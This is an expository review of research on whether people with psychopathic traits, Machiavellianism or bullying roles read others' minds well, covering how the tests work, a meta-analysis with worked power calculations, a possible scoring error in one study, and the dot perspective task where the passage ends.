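# Skilled mindreading without cooperation in psychopathy, Machiavellianism and bullying

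## What mindreading and empathy are, and how they are tested

Mindreading, which psychologists also call theory of mind, is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants, intends or feels. People rely on it to comfort, teach and bargain with one another, but it is just as useful to someone who means harm. A fraudster might read the death notices, visit a widow a month after the funeral and tell her that he worked with her husband. He notices that she feels guilty about the last year of the marriage and guesses correctly that she would do a good deal to make up for it. When he claims that her husband had promised to settle a debt, she offers to pay.

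If understanding other people brings concern for them, people who habitually exploit others should be poor mindreaders, cruel partly because they fail to grasp what their victims go through. If it does not, at least some of them should read people as well as anyone else. Psychologists have studied this in adults with psychopathic traits, adults who score high on Machiavellianism, and children who bully. Their findings are hard to compare because researchers may have measured different abilities under the name "empathy" and selected their participants by different methods.

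### Understanding, sharing and caring

Suppose the widow now goes to the bank with the man. He knows that she believes in the debt and does not know that he never met her husband. This is cognitive theory of mind, the inference of beliefs, knowledge and intentions, and it would be enough for the fraud even if he could not read her face. The clerk does not know what she believes about the money, but he recognises the catch in her voice as shame. This is affective theory of mind, the inference of feelings, and he does it without feeling ashamed himself. A small boy in the queue picks up the strain and starts to whimper, without knowing where it came from. Catching some of another person's feeling in this way is the crudest form of affective empathy. The woman behind him wrongly decides that the widow is ill. She is calm herself, but she wants the widow to be all right and fetches her a chair.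 This is empathic concern, caring about another's welfare and wanting to help. It requires at least a rough idea that something is the matter, though the idea can be mistaken.

The terms are easy to confuse. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, warn in particular against confusing affective theory of mind, which the clerk has, with affective empathy, which the boy has. Inferring beliefs and inferring feelings also seem to rely on partly different brain regions. Song and colleagues cite a review in which both kinds of inference engaged a common set of regions, including the temporoparietal junction, but only inferences about feelings engaged parts of the limbic system and the basal ganglia.

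Sharing a feeling is separable from wanting to help, too. In *Anti-social learning*, an experiment on how people judge others, participants answered separate questions about how bad they felt for someone and how inclined they were to help, and they gave higher ratings on the first. Another person's pain can also cause personal distress, the psychological term for a discomfort centred on oneself, and walking away relieves that as well as helping does.

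In the bank example, each ability belongs to a different person, but within one person they usually occur together. *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of daily life in which taking someone's perspective, catching their emotion and feeling concern for them occurred in isolation only 5% of the time. This is presumably why everyday speech uses one word for them, and why a person who understands without caring strikes us as odd. But the 5% figure doesn't show whether understanding produces concern or whether people who already care try harder to understand.

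Researchers have not agreed on a vocabulary. In an interview for The Transmitter's *The case for redefining ‘theory of mind’*, François Quesque, a psychologist at Université Paris Nanterre, counts more than 40 definitions of empathy in the current literature. He and more than forty other specialists tried to agree on a common lexicon. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) recommend "mentalizing" in place of "mindreading", and "mentalizing about affective states" in place of "affective theory of mind". They would keep "empathy" for experiencing another person's feelings while knowing that the feelings are that person's, which would exclude the boy in the queue. They would also retire "cognitive empathy", a common name for understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, because it largely duplicates "mentalizing". The older terms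 appear throughout the research on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and bullying, so its readers still need to know them.

### Three groups and how researchers identify them

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion and impulsive or antisocial conduct. People have it to varying degrees. Song and colleagues report prevalence estimates of about 1% to 4.5% among adults in general and 10% to 35% among offenders or prisoners.

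The standard measure of psychopathy in prisons and secure hospitals is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their file and scores twenty items from 0 to 2. The items fall into two factors, each with two facets. Factor 1 covers the interpersonal facet (manipulation, pathological lying) and the affective facet (callousness, shallow feeling). Factor 2 covers the lifestyle facet (impulsivity, irresponsibility) and the antisocial facet (criminality, poor control of behaviour). Two people can therefore get the same total for different reasons, one mainly for charm and coldness and the other for a long record of reckless offences. Some critics would drop the antisocial facet because they see crime as a consequence of the personality rather than part of it.

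Lack of empathy is one of the traits that assessors score on the checklist, so a finding that people with high scores care little about others is partly built into the measure. Accuracy in reading minds is not on the checklist, so whether psychopathic people are good or bad at it remains an open empirical question.

Outside institutions researchers mostly use questionnaires. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale copies the checklist's four facets, and the Levenson scale divides the trait into a primary part, close to Factor 1, and a secondary part, close to Factor 2. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure departs further from the checklist and scores three dimensions:

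- boldness, which is social dominance and emotional resilience;
- meanness, which is aggressive competition without regard for others;
- disinhibition, which is weak control of impulses and emotions.

Boldness is the disputed trait because some researchers doubt that confidence and calm under pressure belong to a disorder at all. People in a sample high in boldness may also differ greatly from people in a sample high in meanness. Total scores on the various self-report scales correlate with each other at anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For children and adolescents, researchers measure callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low concern and shallow emotion), usually with questionnaires that a parent, a teacher or the young person fills in.

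Machiavellianism combines a cynical view of people with a willingness to manipulate them for gain. Its classic measure is the Mach-IV, which Richard Christie and Florence Geis published in 1970. Respondents rate how far they agree with twenty statements, some adapted from Machiavelli, such as that one should tell people what they want to hear. Half of the statements express the opposite view, so agreeing with everything does not produce a high score. The scale measures the attitudes to manipulation that people admit to, so someone who scores high may still be clumsy at manipulating others.

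Bullying is repeated aggression against someone who cannot easily fight back, and researchers identify those involved by asking their classmates. In the method that Christina Salmivalli and her colleagues developed in Finland in the 1990s, every child in a class rates how well a series of descriptions fits each classmate. Ringleaders start the bullying and bring others into it. Assistants join in once it has begun, reinforcers laugh or gather to watch, defenders comfort the victim or try to stop it, and outsiders stay away. Classmates also name the victims. Separating ringleaders from assistants matters because planning a humiliation and helping to carry it out may require different amounts of social understanding. Classmates see bullying that teachers miss, but their ratings reflect reputations, so a ringleader who works mostly through others may escape notice.

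The groups overlap because all of them involve getting one's way in ways that harm others. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) describes manipulativeness, emotional detachment and egocentricity as a core that psychopathy and Machiavellianism share with narcissism; psychologists call these three traits the Dark Triad. But the Machiavellian approach is cold and calculated, whereas psychopathy also includes impulsivity, which disrupts long-term plans. Bullying is behavior rather than a trait. A child bullies in a particular class, perhaps for status and perhaps without any marked callousness, and might stop after moving to another school. The labels also come from different informants, since clinicians rate offenders, Machiavellians rate themselves and classmates rate bullies. A result for one group is therefore at most weak evidence about the others.

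### What people do in the tests

The best-known test of mindreading is the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for young children. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play, and while he is away his mother moves it to a green one. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for the chocolate. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi still thinks the chocolate is there. In harder, second-order versions, the participant must say what one character thinks another character believes.

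Story interpretation tests suit older children and adults. The participant reads a short episode in which someone says something that is not literally true, such as a white lie, a bluff or a sarcastic remark, and then has to explain why the person said it. A full mark requires an explanation that fits the speaker's state of mind, such as "she praised the awful hat because she did not want to hurt her aunt". An answer based only on the outward facts, such as "she liked the hat", earns less or nothing.

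The faux pas test measures whether people notice when somebody in a story says something awkward without realising it, for example by criticising a wedding present in front of the friend who gave it. The version in *Theory of mind profile and cerebellar alterations in remitted bipolar disorder* has twenty stories, ten with a faux pas and ten without. Participants say whether anyone said something inappropriate. If they say yes, they answer further questions about what the characters knew and felt. Each faux pas story is worth up to six points. Participants also earn points for recognising that nothing went wrong in the other ten, so those who see insults where there are none score lower. Control questions check that participants followed the plot.

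The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test is quicker to give and very popular. Participants see 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes, each with four words such as "bored", "arrogant", "flustered" and "preoccupied", and pick the word that fits best. The correct answer is the word most people would choose, and nobody checks it against what the person in the photograph felt. According to *Does Having a Sibling Affect Autistic People's Empathy?*, a word became the correct answer if at least five of eight judges chose it and no more than two chose any one of the alternatives, and a large population sample then confirmed the choice.

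The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition comes closer to ordinary life. Participants watch a film of about fifteen minutes in which four people meet for a dinner party. The film stops more than forty times, and each time participants choose which of four descriptions correctly states what a character is thinking, feeling or intending. A participant who chooses a wrong one has read too much into the scene, read too little into it, or ignored mental states, so researchers can count a person's mistakes and see which kind they tend to make.

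In the Imposing Memory Task, the experimenter reads out stories about complicated social situations and then asks questions with two possible answers. Some questions are about facts, and others are about mental states inside mental states, such as whether Emma wanted Sam to think that Jenny knew about the party. The story determines the right answer. The task includes the factual questions because a person can fail the nested ones just by losing track of who was who.

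Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, concluded that most of the classic mindreading tests do not require anyone to represent another person's mental state. They proposed two criteria for a genuine test. Passing it must require representing a mental state, and it must also require keeping that state apart from one's own. The Maxi task shows why the second criterion is needed. The child knows that the chocolate is in the green cupboard and has to set this knowledge aside to answer for Maxi. If Maxi had seen his mother move the chocolate, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it is.

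Song and colleagues use this proposal to classify the tests. They judge that false-belief tasks, story interpretation, the faux pas test, the dinner-party film and the Imposing Memory Task meet both criteria, and that the Eyes test meets neither. A participant can succeed on the Eyes test by recognising an expression and knowing the word for it, without thinking about what the person believes or wants. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such measures, reports that the test's developers suggested a similar process, in which participants rapidly and automatically match remembered expressions to a vocabulary of mental states. Participants also have no view of their own about whatever the photographed person is looking at, so they have nothing to set aside.

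Part of the case for the Eyes test was that autistic people do badly on it. But Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, suggest that these low scores might come from alexithymia and have little to do with theory of mind. Many autistic people have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, which also makes it harder to recognize emotion in faces.

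The Eyes test still has some value, because a fraudster profits from spotting shame in a face whatever psychologists call that skill. But its scores are limited evidence of how well someone understands beliefs and intentions. This matters for psychopathy, because 87 of the 142 results that Song and colleagues pooled came from tests that fail at least one of the criteria, and 39 came from the Eyes test alone.

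The better tests also have problems when used with adults. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) reviewed 273 studies and found 75 different measures. Ceiling effects were common, meaning that so many people scored near the maximum that the test could not separate good mindreaders from very good ones. There was little evidence that the measures give consistent results or capture what they are meant to, and scores on different tests did not reliably correlate. This is partly because psychologists built many of the tests to chart children's development or to separate patients from healthy people, and a test that does this well may hardly distinguish one healthy adult from another. A study could therefore find no difference between an unusually gifted manipulator and an ordinary person because both got full marks.

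Participants in all six tests are also asked the question, whereas the widow's visitor had to ask himself what she was feeling. People may be able to read minds without being inclined to do so, and testing for the inclination takes other methods, such as a task in which people count dots while someone else is in view.

### Why questionnaires about one's own empathy are poor evidence of skill

Asking people how empathic they are is much easier than testing them, and a large share of the research relies on self-report. On the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy, people rate how strongly they agree with 31 statements. One affective item is "People I am with have a strong influence on my mood", and one cognitive item is about finding it hard to see things from the other person's point of view. But people who are bad at mindreading may never find out about their mistakes, so they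 may misjudge their own ability.

Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, tested this across 85 studies with 14,327 participants. People's ratings of their own cognitive empathy, or how well they understand others, explained about 1% of the variance in their task performance (a correlation of roughly 0.1). Their ratings of affective empathy, or how much they share others' feelings, predicted performance about equally well. The relation was no stronger in clinical and forensic samples than in ordinary ones.

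An average like this could hide stronger links, and the individual results did vary widely. So in three studies with a total of 2,376 people, Sunahara and colleagues separated the habit of taking others' perspectives from the tendency to catch their good and bad moods. They compared each with performance on tasks ranging from recognising expressions to inferring thoughts, and still found little connection. How easily people identified their own emotions predicted performance better than how empathic they thought they were.

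The newest study to check this had a similar result. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, Utanğaç and Lander (2026) gave 227 adults the questionnaire above and the Multifaceted Empathy Test, in which people look at 40 photographs of emotional situations and choose which of four words describes what the person feels. The participants also had to recognise emotions in moving faces. Those who scored higher for cognitive empathy on the test did better at this, while those who rated their own cognitive empathy highly showed no such advantage. The link with the test appeared even though the test's internal consistency was only moderate (0.60, where 1 is perfect), which weakens any correlation. Some agreement was to be expected, since both tasks depend on reading emotion from people's appearance.

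*Measures of empathy and compassion* also suggests, more charitably, that questionnaires and tasks may measure different things. Sunahara and colleagues point out that people who describe themselves in general terms tend to draw more on settled beliefs about themselves than on particular occasions. They may also be reporting how much they want to understand others, which is worth knowing but is not evidence of skill. A con man who finds other people tedious could truthfully report that he seldom tries to see things their way, and still be very good at it when he can make money from it.

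Affective empathy is harder to measure without self-report, because feelings have no correct answer to score against. Even the Multifaceted Empathy Test, which counts as a performance measure, bases its affective score on people's ratings, from 0 to 9, of how much they empathise with the person in a picture. Researchers can instead measure bodily responses to someone else's distress and, for concern, what people do when helping requires a sacrifice.

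Studies of psychopathy have another problem when they measure both psychopathy and empathy by questionnaire. The psychopathy scale that Utanğaç and Lander used has a subscale for the ability to understand other people's emotional states, so it partly overlaps with an empathy questionnaire. People who describe themselves as cold and uninterested in others will do so on both questionnaires, and the two scores will correlate however well those people read minds.

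## How well psychopathic people infer thoughts and feelings when asked

### Where the claim of intact skill comes from

In *Theory of mind in the psychopath* (1996), Blair, Sellars and colleagues asked 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 comparison participants in Britain to explain remarks made by characters in stories. The psychopathic group did about as well as the comparison group. Richell, Mitchell and colleagues got a similar result in *Theory of mind and psychopathy* (2003), which compared 19 psychopathic men with 18 others on the Eyes test.

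Dolan and Fullam (2004), in *Theory of mind and mentalizing ability in antisocial personality disorders with and without psychopathy*, gave the faux pas test to 28 psychopathic men and 57 comparison men. They thought the psychopathic men's main problem was indifference to the person whose feelings were hurt, more than failure to see that person's point of view.

In later reviews, Blair argued that psychopathic people have trouble feeling what others feel and learning from others' distress, but are fairly good at working out what others think. This fits common sense, since it seems hard to deceive people without some idea of what they believe.

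Shamay-Tsoory, Harari and colleagues (2010) tested judgements of thoughts and feelings separately in *The role of the orbitofrontal cortex in affective theory of mind deficits in criminal offenders with psychopathic tendencies*. Participants saw a cartoon face called Yoni surrounded by pictures, and used his gaze and expression to judge which picture he was thinking of or which one he liked. The men with more psychopathic traits did worse on the questions about feelings but no worse on those about thoughts. Brook and Kosson (2013) also found a deficit for feelings in *Impaired Cognitive Empathy in Criminal Psychopathy*. They showed 103 male offenders recordings of people describing emotional events from their own lives, and the more psychopathic men judged the speakers' feelings less accurately. Deming, Dargis and colleagues (2020), in *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions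 in neural activity during affective perspective-taking*, suggest that psychopathic people understand what others know and believe but misjudge what other people feel, which would reconcile the early studies with the later ones.

The evidence that psychopathic people are no worse at inferring thoughts is thin. Song and colleagues count only 37 men in the Yoni study. If a study of 37 people finds a correlation of zero, the true value could still lie between about -0.3 and 0.3, so a study this small can't rule out a sizeable deficit. Song and colleagues also judge that the Yoni task, like the Eyes test, meets neither of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria.

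### The pooled result

Song and colleagues combined 142 results from 42 studies published between 1996 and 2022, with 7,463 participants in total. They included only tests that score answers as correct or incorrect. They excluded studies that only asked people to name basic facial expressions, and samples with intellectual disabilities or autism. More psychopathic people did slightly worse on average, with a pooled correlation of -0.126 between psychopathic traits and test performance (95% interval -0.168 to -0.083). The table gives the main breakdowns. The numbers of studies within a breakdown do not add up to 42 because some studies contributed to both rows and others to neither.

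| Results pooled | Studies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 42 | -0.126 | -0.168 to -0.083 |
| Inferring beliefs and intentions | 11 | -0.146 | -0.236 to -0.056 |
| Inferring feelings | 25 | -0.118 | -0.163 to -0.071 |
| Tests that meet both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria | 19 | -0.112 | -0.179 to -0.045 |
| Tests that fail at least one criterion | 29 | -0.135 | -0.188 to -0.081 |
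| Prison, forensic and psychiatric samples | 14 | -0.107 | -0.237 to 0.023 |
| Community samples | 19 | -0.170 | -0.218 to -0.123 |
| Adults | 26 | -0.147 | -0.198 to -0.097 |
| Children and adolescents | 11 | -0.111 | -0.181 to -0.041 |
| Interpersonal and affective traits | 14 | -0.130 | -0.191 to -0.069 |
| Lifestyle and antisocial traits | 10 | -0.112 | -0.192 to -0.033 |

Psychopathic people's deficit in inferring beliefs and intentions was, if anything, a little larger than their deficit in inferring feelings, and the two did not differ reliably (p = 0.70). This does not support the idea that they understand beliefs but miss feelings. The result surprised Song and colleagues, who allow that the tests might have hidden a real difference, since many of them draw on several social skills at once. The comparison also includes only 11 studies of beliefs and intentions.

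The stricter tests produced much the same results as the looser ones, so it is hard to attribute the whole deficit to trouble reading faces or knowing the words for emotions.

The prison, forensic and psychiatric samples contain the people most readers think of as psychopaths. The interval for these samples includes zero, but it also includes a deficit nearly twice as large as the overall one. The largest advantage it includes is 0.023, which is trivial. The data therefore fit a moderate deficit or none, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopathic offenders are on average unusually good mindreaders.

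Only one of Song and colleagues' eight comparisons, the last in the table, found a significant difference (p = 0.037). Interpersonal and affective traits, which include manipulation and callousness, were associated with slightly worse performance than impulsive and antisocial traits (-0.130 versus -0.112). This is weak evidence, because the difference is tiny and eight comparisons at the usual threshold carry roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive. Still, if manipulative people were expert mindreaders, the difference should run in the other direction. The review couldn't test this properly because too few studies reported manipulativeness separately from callousness.

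The results also varied a lot from study to study. Song and colleagues estimate that 79% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling chance, and their comparisons explain little of it. The average may therefore describe some groups badly. It does not seem to depend on a few odd results, since removing three outliers only moved it to -0.113. They also found little sign that journals had exaggerated the deficit by preferring striking results. One adjustment for missing studies made the deficit larger (-0.164), though such adjustments are rough when results vary this much.

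### How large the deficit is, and what small studies could have found

A correlation of -0.126 is small by the standards of clinical psychology, and it means that psychopathic traits account for under 2% of the variation in test scores. Song and colleagues compare it with pooled correlations for other conditions, which are about 0.5 in size for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

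For two equally large groups, one high and one low in psychopathic traits, the standard formula for the gap between their average scores is d = 2r/√(1 - r²), where d is in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread within a group. With r = 0.126, the gap is 0.252/0.992, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow the same bell curve apart from this shift, the difference between two people picked at random, one from each group, has a spread √2 times as wide as the scores themselves. The person from the high group then scores higher with probability Φ(-0.254/√2), or about 43%, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the groups were equal, the probability would be 50%.

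The early studies were unlikely to detect a gap of that same quarter of a standard deviation. With 25 people in each group, the observed gap has a standard error of about 0.28 standard deviations (√(1/25 + 1/25)). It must be about twice that, or 0.57, to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the true gap is 0.25, chance has to exaggerate it for the result to reach significance, which happens about 14% of the time. The probability is about 12% for the 19 and 18 men who took the Eyes test, and about 19% for Dolan and Fullam's 28 and 57 men. Even if the true gap were 0.25 in all three studies, there would be a 61% chance that none of them found a significant difference.

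These studies compared people from opposite ends of the scale, where the gap should be wider than in an even split. But even if the true gap were twice as large, a study comparing two groups of 25 would have detected it only about four times in ten.

The 1996 study was likely to produce a null result whether psychopathic people had a slight deficit in mindreading, a slight advantage or neither, so its result doesn't show that their mindreading is intact. Most later studies were not much better able to detect a slight difference. Song and colleagues estimate that the median study had about a 22% chance of detecting the pooled effect, even with a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. They recommend about 388 participants for an 80% chance.

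Easy tests can hide differences too. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, every boy with psychopathic tendencies scored the full 14 points on the belief tasks, and the comparison boys averaged 13.93. The boys with psychopathic tendencies understood false beliefs, but they might have done worse than the comparison boys on harder tasks.

Because the average deficit is small, many people high in psychopathic traits still do well on these tests. In the same imaginary groups, about 40% of them score above the average of the low group, and about 6% score as well as the top tenth of that group. These are estimates for test scores, and since the tests are imprecise, the gap in underlying ability could be somewhat wider. Still, the findings are consistent with some psychopathic people reading others very well. A clinician who reports having met several such people may be right about their ability and wrong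 only in thinking them typical.

### What a lower score might mean

Psychopathic people are slightly worse than average at reading others, but Song and colleagues suggest that many may not need much insight to manipulate them. They may rely on stock assumptions about what people think, or on shallow flattery and deception that don't require understanding the particular target. Song and colleagues add that psychopathic people's attempts at charm can seem exaggerated or insincere. A man who tells fifty widows the same story about an unpaid debt needs only one of them to believe him. Her family, who never hear about the other forty-nine, would think he was a subtle judge of character. Nobody has yet compared how often psychopathic people's manipulation works with how well they do on mindreading tests, and Song and colleagues call for research on whether the manipulation gets them what they want.

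Studies of prisoners may also miss the most skilled manipulators, since prisons hold the ones who got caught. If the skilled ones stay out of prison, community samples should show a weaker deficit or even an advantage. But the correlation in community samples was -0.170, the strongest in the table. This is some evidence against the idea, though not very strong, because few people in these samples are extremely psychopathic and a handful of gifted ones would hardly affect the correlation.

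Low scores might also reflect low effort. People who do not care what others think may not try hard when a psychologist asks them about characters at a dinner party, and might do better if money depended on how well they did. The pooled figures cannot separate ability from motivation. Deming and colleagues offered participants money for good performance in half of their experiment, but their main analyses combined the paid and unpaid halves.

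Other traits may also affect performance. In *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies*, Gillespie, Mitchell and Abu-Akel (2017) had 55 healthy adults judge the mental states of actors in a short film. Performance tended to be worse when psychopathic tendencies were combined with autistic traits, and better when they were combined with unusual, psychotic-like experiences. A study that measures only psychopathy would group these people together. The sample was small, so the specific pattern needs replicating, but effects like this could be one reason results vary so much between studies.

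### A study in which meaner people did better

The most striking recent contrary result comes from Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), who had also worked on the review. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, they tested 92 healthy adults, most of them women, with an average age of about 20. The participants watched the dinner-party film and filled in the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure. The researchers expected psychopathic traits to go with worse performance, but higher scores for meanness, one of the measure's three scales, went with better performance.

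Each extra point of meanness went with 0.21 fewer errors when gender, estimated IQ, autistic traits and the other two psychopathy scores were held constant. Someone eight points meaner, about one standard deviation, would make roughly 1.7 fewer errors on the 45 questions. The average person made between ten and eleven. The advantage was significant for questions about beliefs and intentions. Meaner participants also made fewer errors about feelings, but that difference could have been due to chance. They were also less inclined to read too much into a scene. Gillespie and Abu-Akel attribute this to a general lack of alertness to emotional signals in psychopathy, which might protect people from seeing meanings that aren't there.

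This is what one would expect of a cold but perceptive manipulator, but the questionnaire scores are very odd. The meanness scale has 19 items worth up to three points each, so the maximum score is 57, and this sample averaged 43.98. *Further Evidence for Reliability and Validity of the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* (van Dongen, Drislane and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 12.26 among 496 Dutch adults from the community and 16.12 among forensic psychiatric patients. Two studies of pupil responses to emotional material, *As Far as the Eye Can See* and *A reduction in the pupil’s response to affective sounds in psychopathy*, give averages of 12.60 and 17.5. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that a group of mostly female students and other young adults was far more callous than the patients of a secure hospital.

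One possible explanation is that the scoring was reversed, so that the kind answer to each item earned three points and the callous answer none. If so, the last row of the next table gives the correct averages, calculated by subtracting the published averages from the maximum scores.

| Sample | Boldness (maximum 57) | Meanness (maximum 57) | Disinhibition (maximum 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and Abu-Akel, as published | 26.10 | 43.98 | 40.84 |
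| van Dongen and colleagues, community | 31.08 | 12.26 | 11.46 |
| van Dongen and colleagues, forensic patients | 30.59 | 16.12 | 26.66 |
| *As Far as the Eye Can See* | 29.44 | 12.60 | 14.18 |
| *A reduction in the pupil’s response to affective sounds in psychopathy* | 34.3 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Gillespie and Abu-Akel, if scored backwards | 30.90 | 13.02 | 19.16 |

Reversing the scores makes boldness and meanness look ordinary and brings disinhibition much closer to the other community samples. The range of meanness scores also supports reversing them. It ran from 19 to 57, so at least one participant apparently gave the most callous possible answer to all 19 items. Reversed, the scores would run from 0 to 38, and at least one person would have denied every callous statement, which is much more plausible for a group of healthy volunteers.

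Gillespie and Abu-Akel noticed that their averages were "somewhat higher" than in other Western samples. They cite a similar community sample from Weidacker, O'Farrell and colleagues (2017), in *Psychopathy and impulsivity*, which averaged 49.3 for boldness, 35.8 for meanness and 36.0 for disinhibition. But 49.3 is far from 26.10. Weidacker and colleagues' figures would look normal if each item had been scored from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, since subtracting one point per item leaves 30.3, 16.8 and 16.0. The same correction doesn't work for the 2025 figures, because some participants there scored as low as 9 for boldness, and the lowest possible score on 19 items worth at least one point each is 19.

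Research groups number the answers differently, so a scoring mistake would be easy to make. Van Dongen and colleagues gave "true" three points and "false" none, while Weidacker and colleagues describe the opposite order. In *Meanness trumps language*, a study of moral choices, "true" counted as 1 and "false" as 4.

If the scores did run backwards, callous people would have made more errors. That would agree with the review and with an earlier study of 342 adolescents in psychiatric care by Sharp and Vanwoerden (2014), in which callous participants more often read too much into the same film. This does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because the sample may have been unusual. Any error may also lie only in the published averages and not in the analysis. The journal does not seem to have issued a correction. The data are available on request, and checking the raw answers should settle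 the matter. Until someone does, the study is a poor basis for saying that callous people read minds better than others.

### Similar answers from different brain activity

Psychopathic people might also reach the same answers as others in a different way. On this view, most people work out what someone feels partly by feeling a little of it themselves, while psychopathic people reason it out from the facts. Researchers can't distinguish these methods by test scores alone, so they have looked at brain activity.

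*In psychopathic patients emotion attribution modulates activity in outcome-related brain areas* (Sommer, Sodian and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of 14 psychopathic and 14 other patients in Germany. The patients saw cartoon stories in which a character either got what he wanted or did not, and had to say how the character felt. Both groups did equally well, but their brain activity differed. The comparison patients showed more activity in regions that some researchers associate with mirroring other people, while the psychopathic patients showed more in regions associated with attention and with monitoring outcomes. Sommer and colleagues took this as a sign of more rational, outcome-oriented processing in the psychopathic patients.

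The equal scores are weak evidence because, with 14 people in each group, the chance of detecting a deficit of a quarter of a standard deviation is about 10%. The brain activity is also ambiguous, since regions such as the orbitofrontal cortex take part in many different tasks. The psychopathic patients may have been calculating how the character felt, or they may just have paid more attention to how the story turned out.

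It can also be unclear when a difference in brain response arises. The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* discusses a 2012 study by Sebastian and colleagues of adolescents with conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits. These adolescents judged the feelings of cartoon characters as well as other adolescents did, but had a weaker response in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion. The analysis covered the whole trial, from the first sight of the cartoon to the answer, so the adolescents may have reacted less to the picture itself and then worked out the feeling in the usual way.

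A larger study by Deming and colleagues only partly supports the idea. They scanned 94 men in two Wisconsin prisons while the men looked at pictures of two people interacting, with a shape covering one person's face. On half of the trials, the men chose which of two emotional faces belonged behind the shape, which they could only do by understanding the scene. On the other half, they just matched the shape. The men chose the right face 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

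Compared with the shapes, neither overall accuracy nor brain activity was related to psychopathy. But when the researchers compared each emotion with neutral scenes, the more psychopathic men were less accurate about fear, sadness and happiness, though not about anger. Their brain activity was detectably lower only for fear, in areas that included the left anterior insula, which contributes both to having emotions and to understanding other people's. A separate but equally good route would produce different brain activity without lower accuracy, and the results for fear, sadness and happiness don't fit that pattern.

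Deming and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the result on fear. Frightening scenes contain a threat, such as a spider or an attacker with a bat, and the more psychopathic men may have responded less to the threat than to the frightened person. Each emotion also had only 14 trials, so the scans may have missed weaker differences for sadness and happiness.

Following children as they grow up may be a better way to look for a second route to theory of mind. Satlof-Bedrick, Waller and Olson (2019), in *Emotion versus cognition*, found that understanding emotions seemed to help most children develop theory of mind. Children with high callous-unemotional traits appeared to develop it despite their difficulties with emotion. If people with psychopathic traits keep getting better at using a second route, the deficit should shrink with age, but Song and colleagues found it no smaller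 in adults than in children and adolescents.

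## Whether psychopathic people take others' perspectives without being asked

Mindreading tests measure how well people take someone else's point of view when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted. For example, a man who parks across his neighbour's drive may not think about whether she can get her car out, even though he could tell you that she can't if you asked him.

In *Thinking about Others' Minds*, Roberts, McCrory and colleagues (2020) distinguish the ability to think about other minds from the propensity to do so. They suspect that children with conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits have the ability but a weak propensity. These children can manipulate others for gain, which seems to require some mindreading, but they will also attack a visibly upset child if they stand to gain from it.

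The simplest way to measure how inclined people are to take others' perspectives is to ask them. Questionnaires are poor evidence of skill, but they may be better evidence of inclination. *Confusing my viewpoint with his* (Bigot, Tiberi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the perspective-taking items on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a widely used empathy questionnaire, mainly capture whether people try to see things as others do. Roberts and colleagues gave these items to boys aged 11 to 16. The 28 boys with conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits averaged 10.9, compared with 13.9 for boys with conduct problems alone and 15.0 for boys with neither. The first group scored about 0.9 standard deviations below the last, which is a large difference. Parents and teachers rated the callous-unemotional traits, so the result doesn't just reflect boys describing themselves as cold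 on two questionnaires. Still, a teenage boy may not know how often he considers other people's views, or may not want to admit it.

### How the dot task works

The best-known attempt to measure propensity without self-report is the dot perspective task, which Samson and colleagues introduced in 2010. Participants look at a picture of a room. A human figure, the avatar, stands in the middle and faces one of the side walls. Dots appear on one or both of these walls. The participant can see all the dots, but the avatar can see only those on the wall she faces.

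Each trial starts with the word "YOU" or "SHE", which indicates whose view the participant should judge. A digit from 0 to 3 follows, and then the room appears. The participant presses one key if the digit matches the number of dots visible from that point of view and another key if it doesn't. Suppose the avatar has two dots in front of her and one behind. The right number is three on a "YOU" trial, usually called a self trial, and two on a "SHE" trial, or other trial. Trials like this one are inconsistent because the participant and the avatar see different numbers of dots. On consistent trials, every dot is on the wall the avatar faces, so they see the same number.

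Researchers compare response times on the two kinds of trial, usually counting only those on which the digit matched and the participant answered correctly. Two subtractions give the two kinds of interference:

- egocentric interference = time on inconsistent other trials minus time on consistent other trials;
- altercentric interference = time on inconsistent self trials minus time on consistent self trials.

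The first measures how much people's own view slows them down when they judge what the avatar sees, and the second measures how much the avatar's view slows them down when they judge what they themselves see. The times in this table are invented and are in milliseconds.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Self trials, consistent | 600 | 600 |
| Self trials, inconsistent | 650 | 600 |
| Altercentric interference | 50 | 0 |
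| Other trials, consistent | 620 | 620 |
| Other trials, inconsistent | 700 | 700 |
| Egocentric interference | 80 | 80 |

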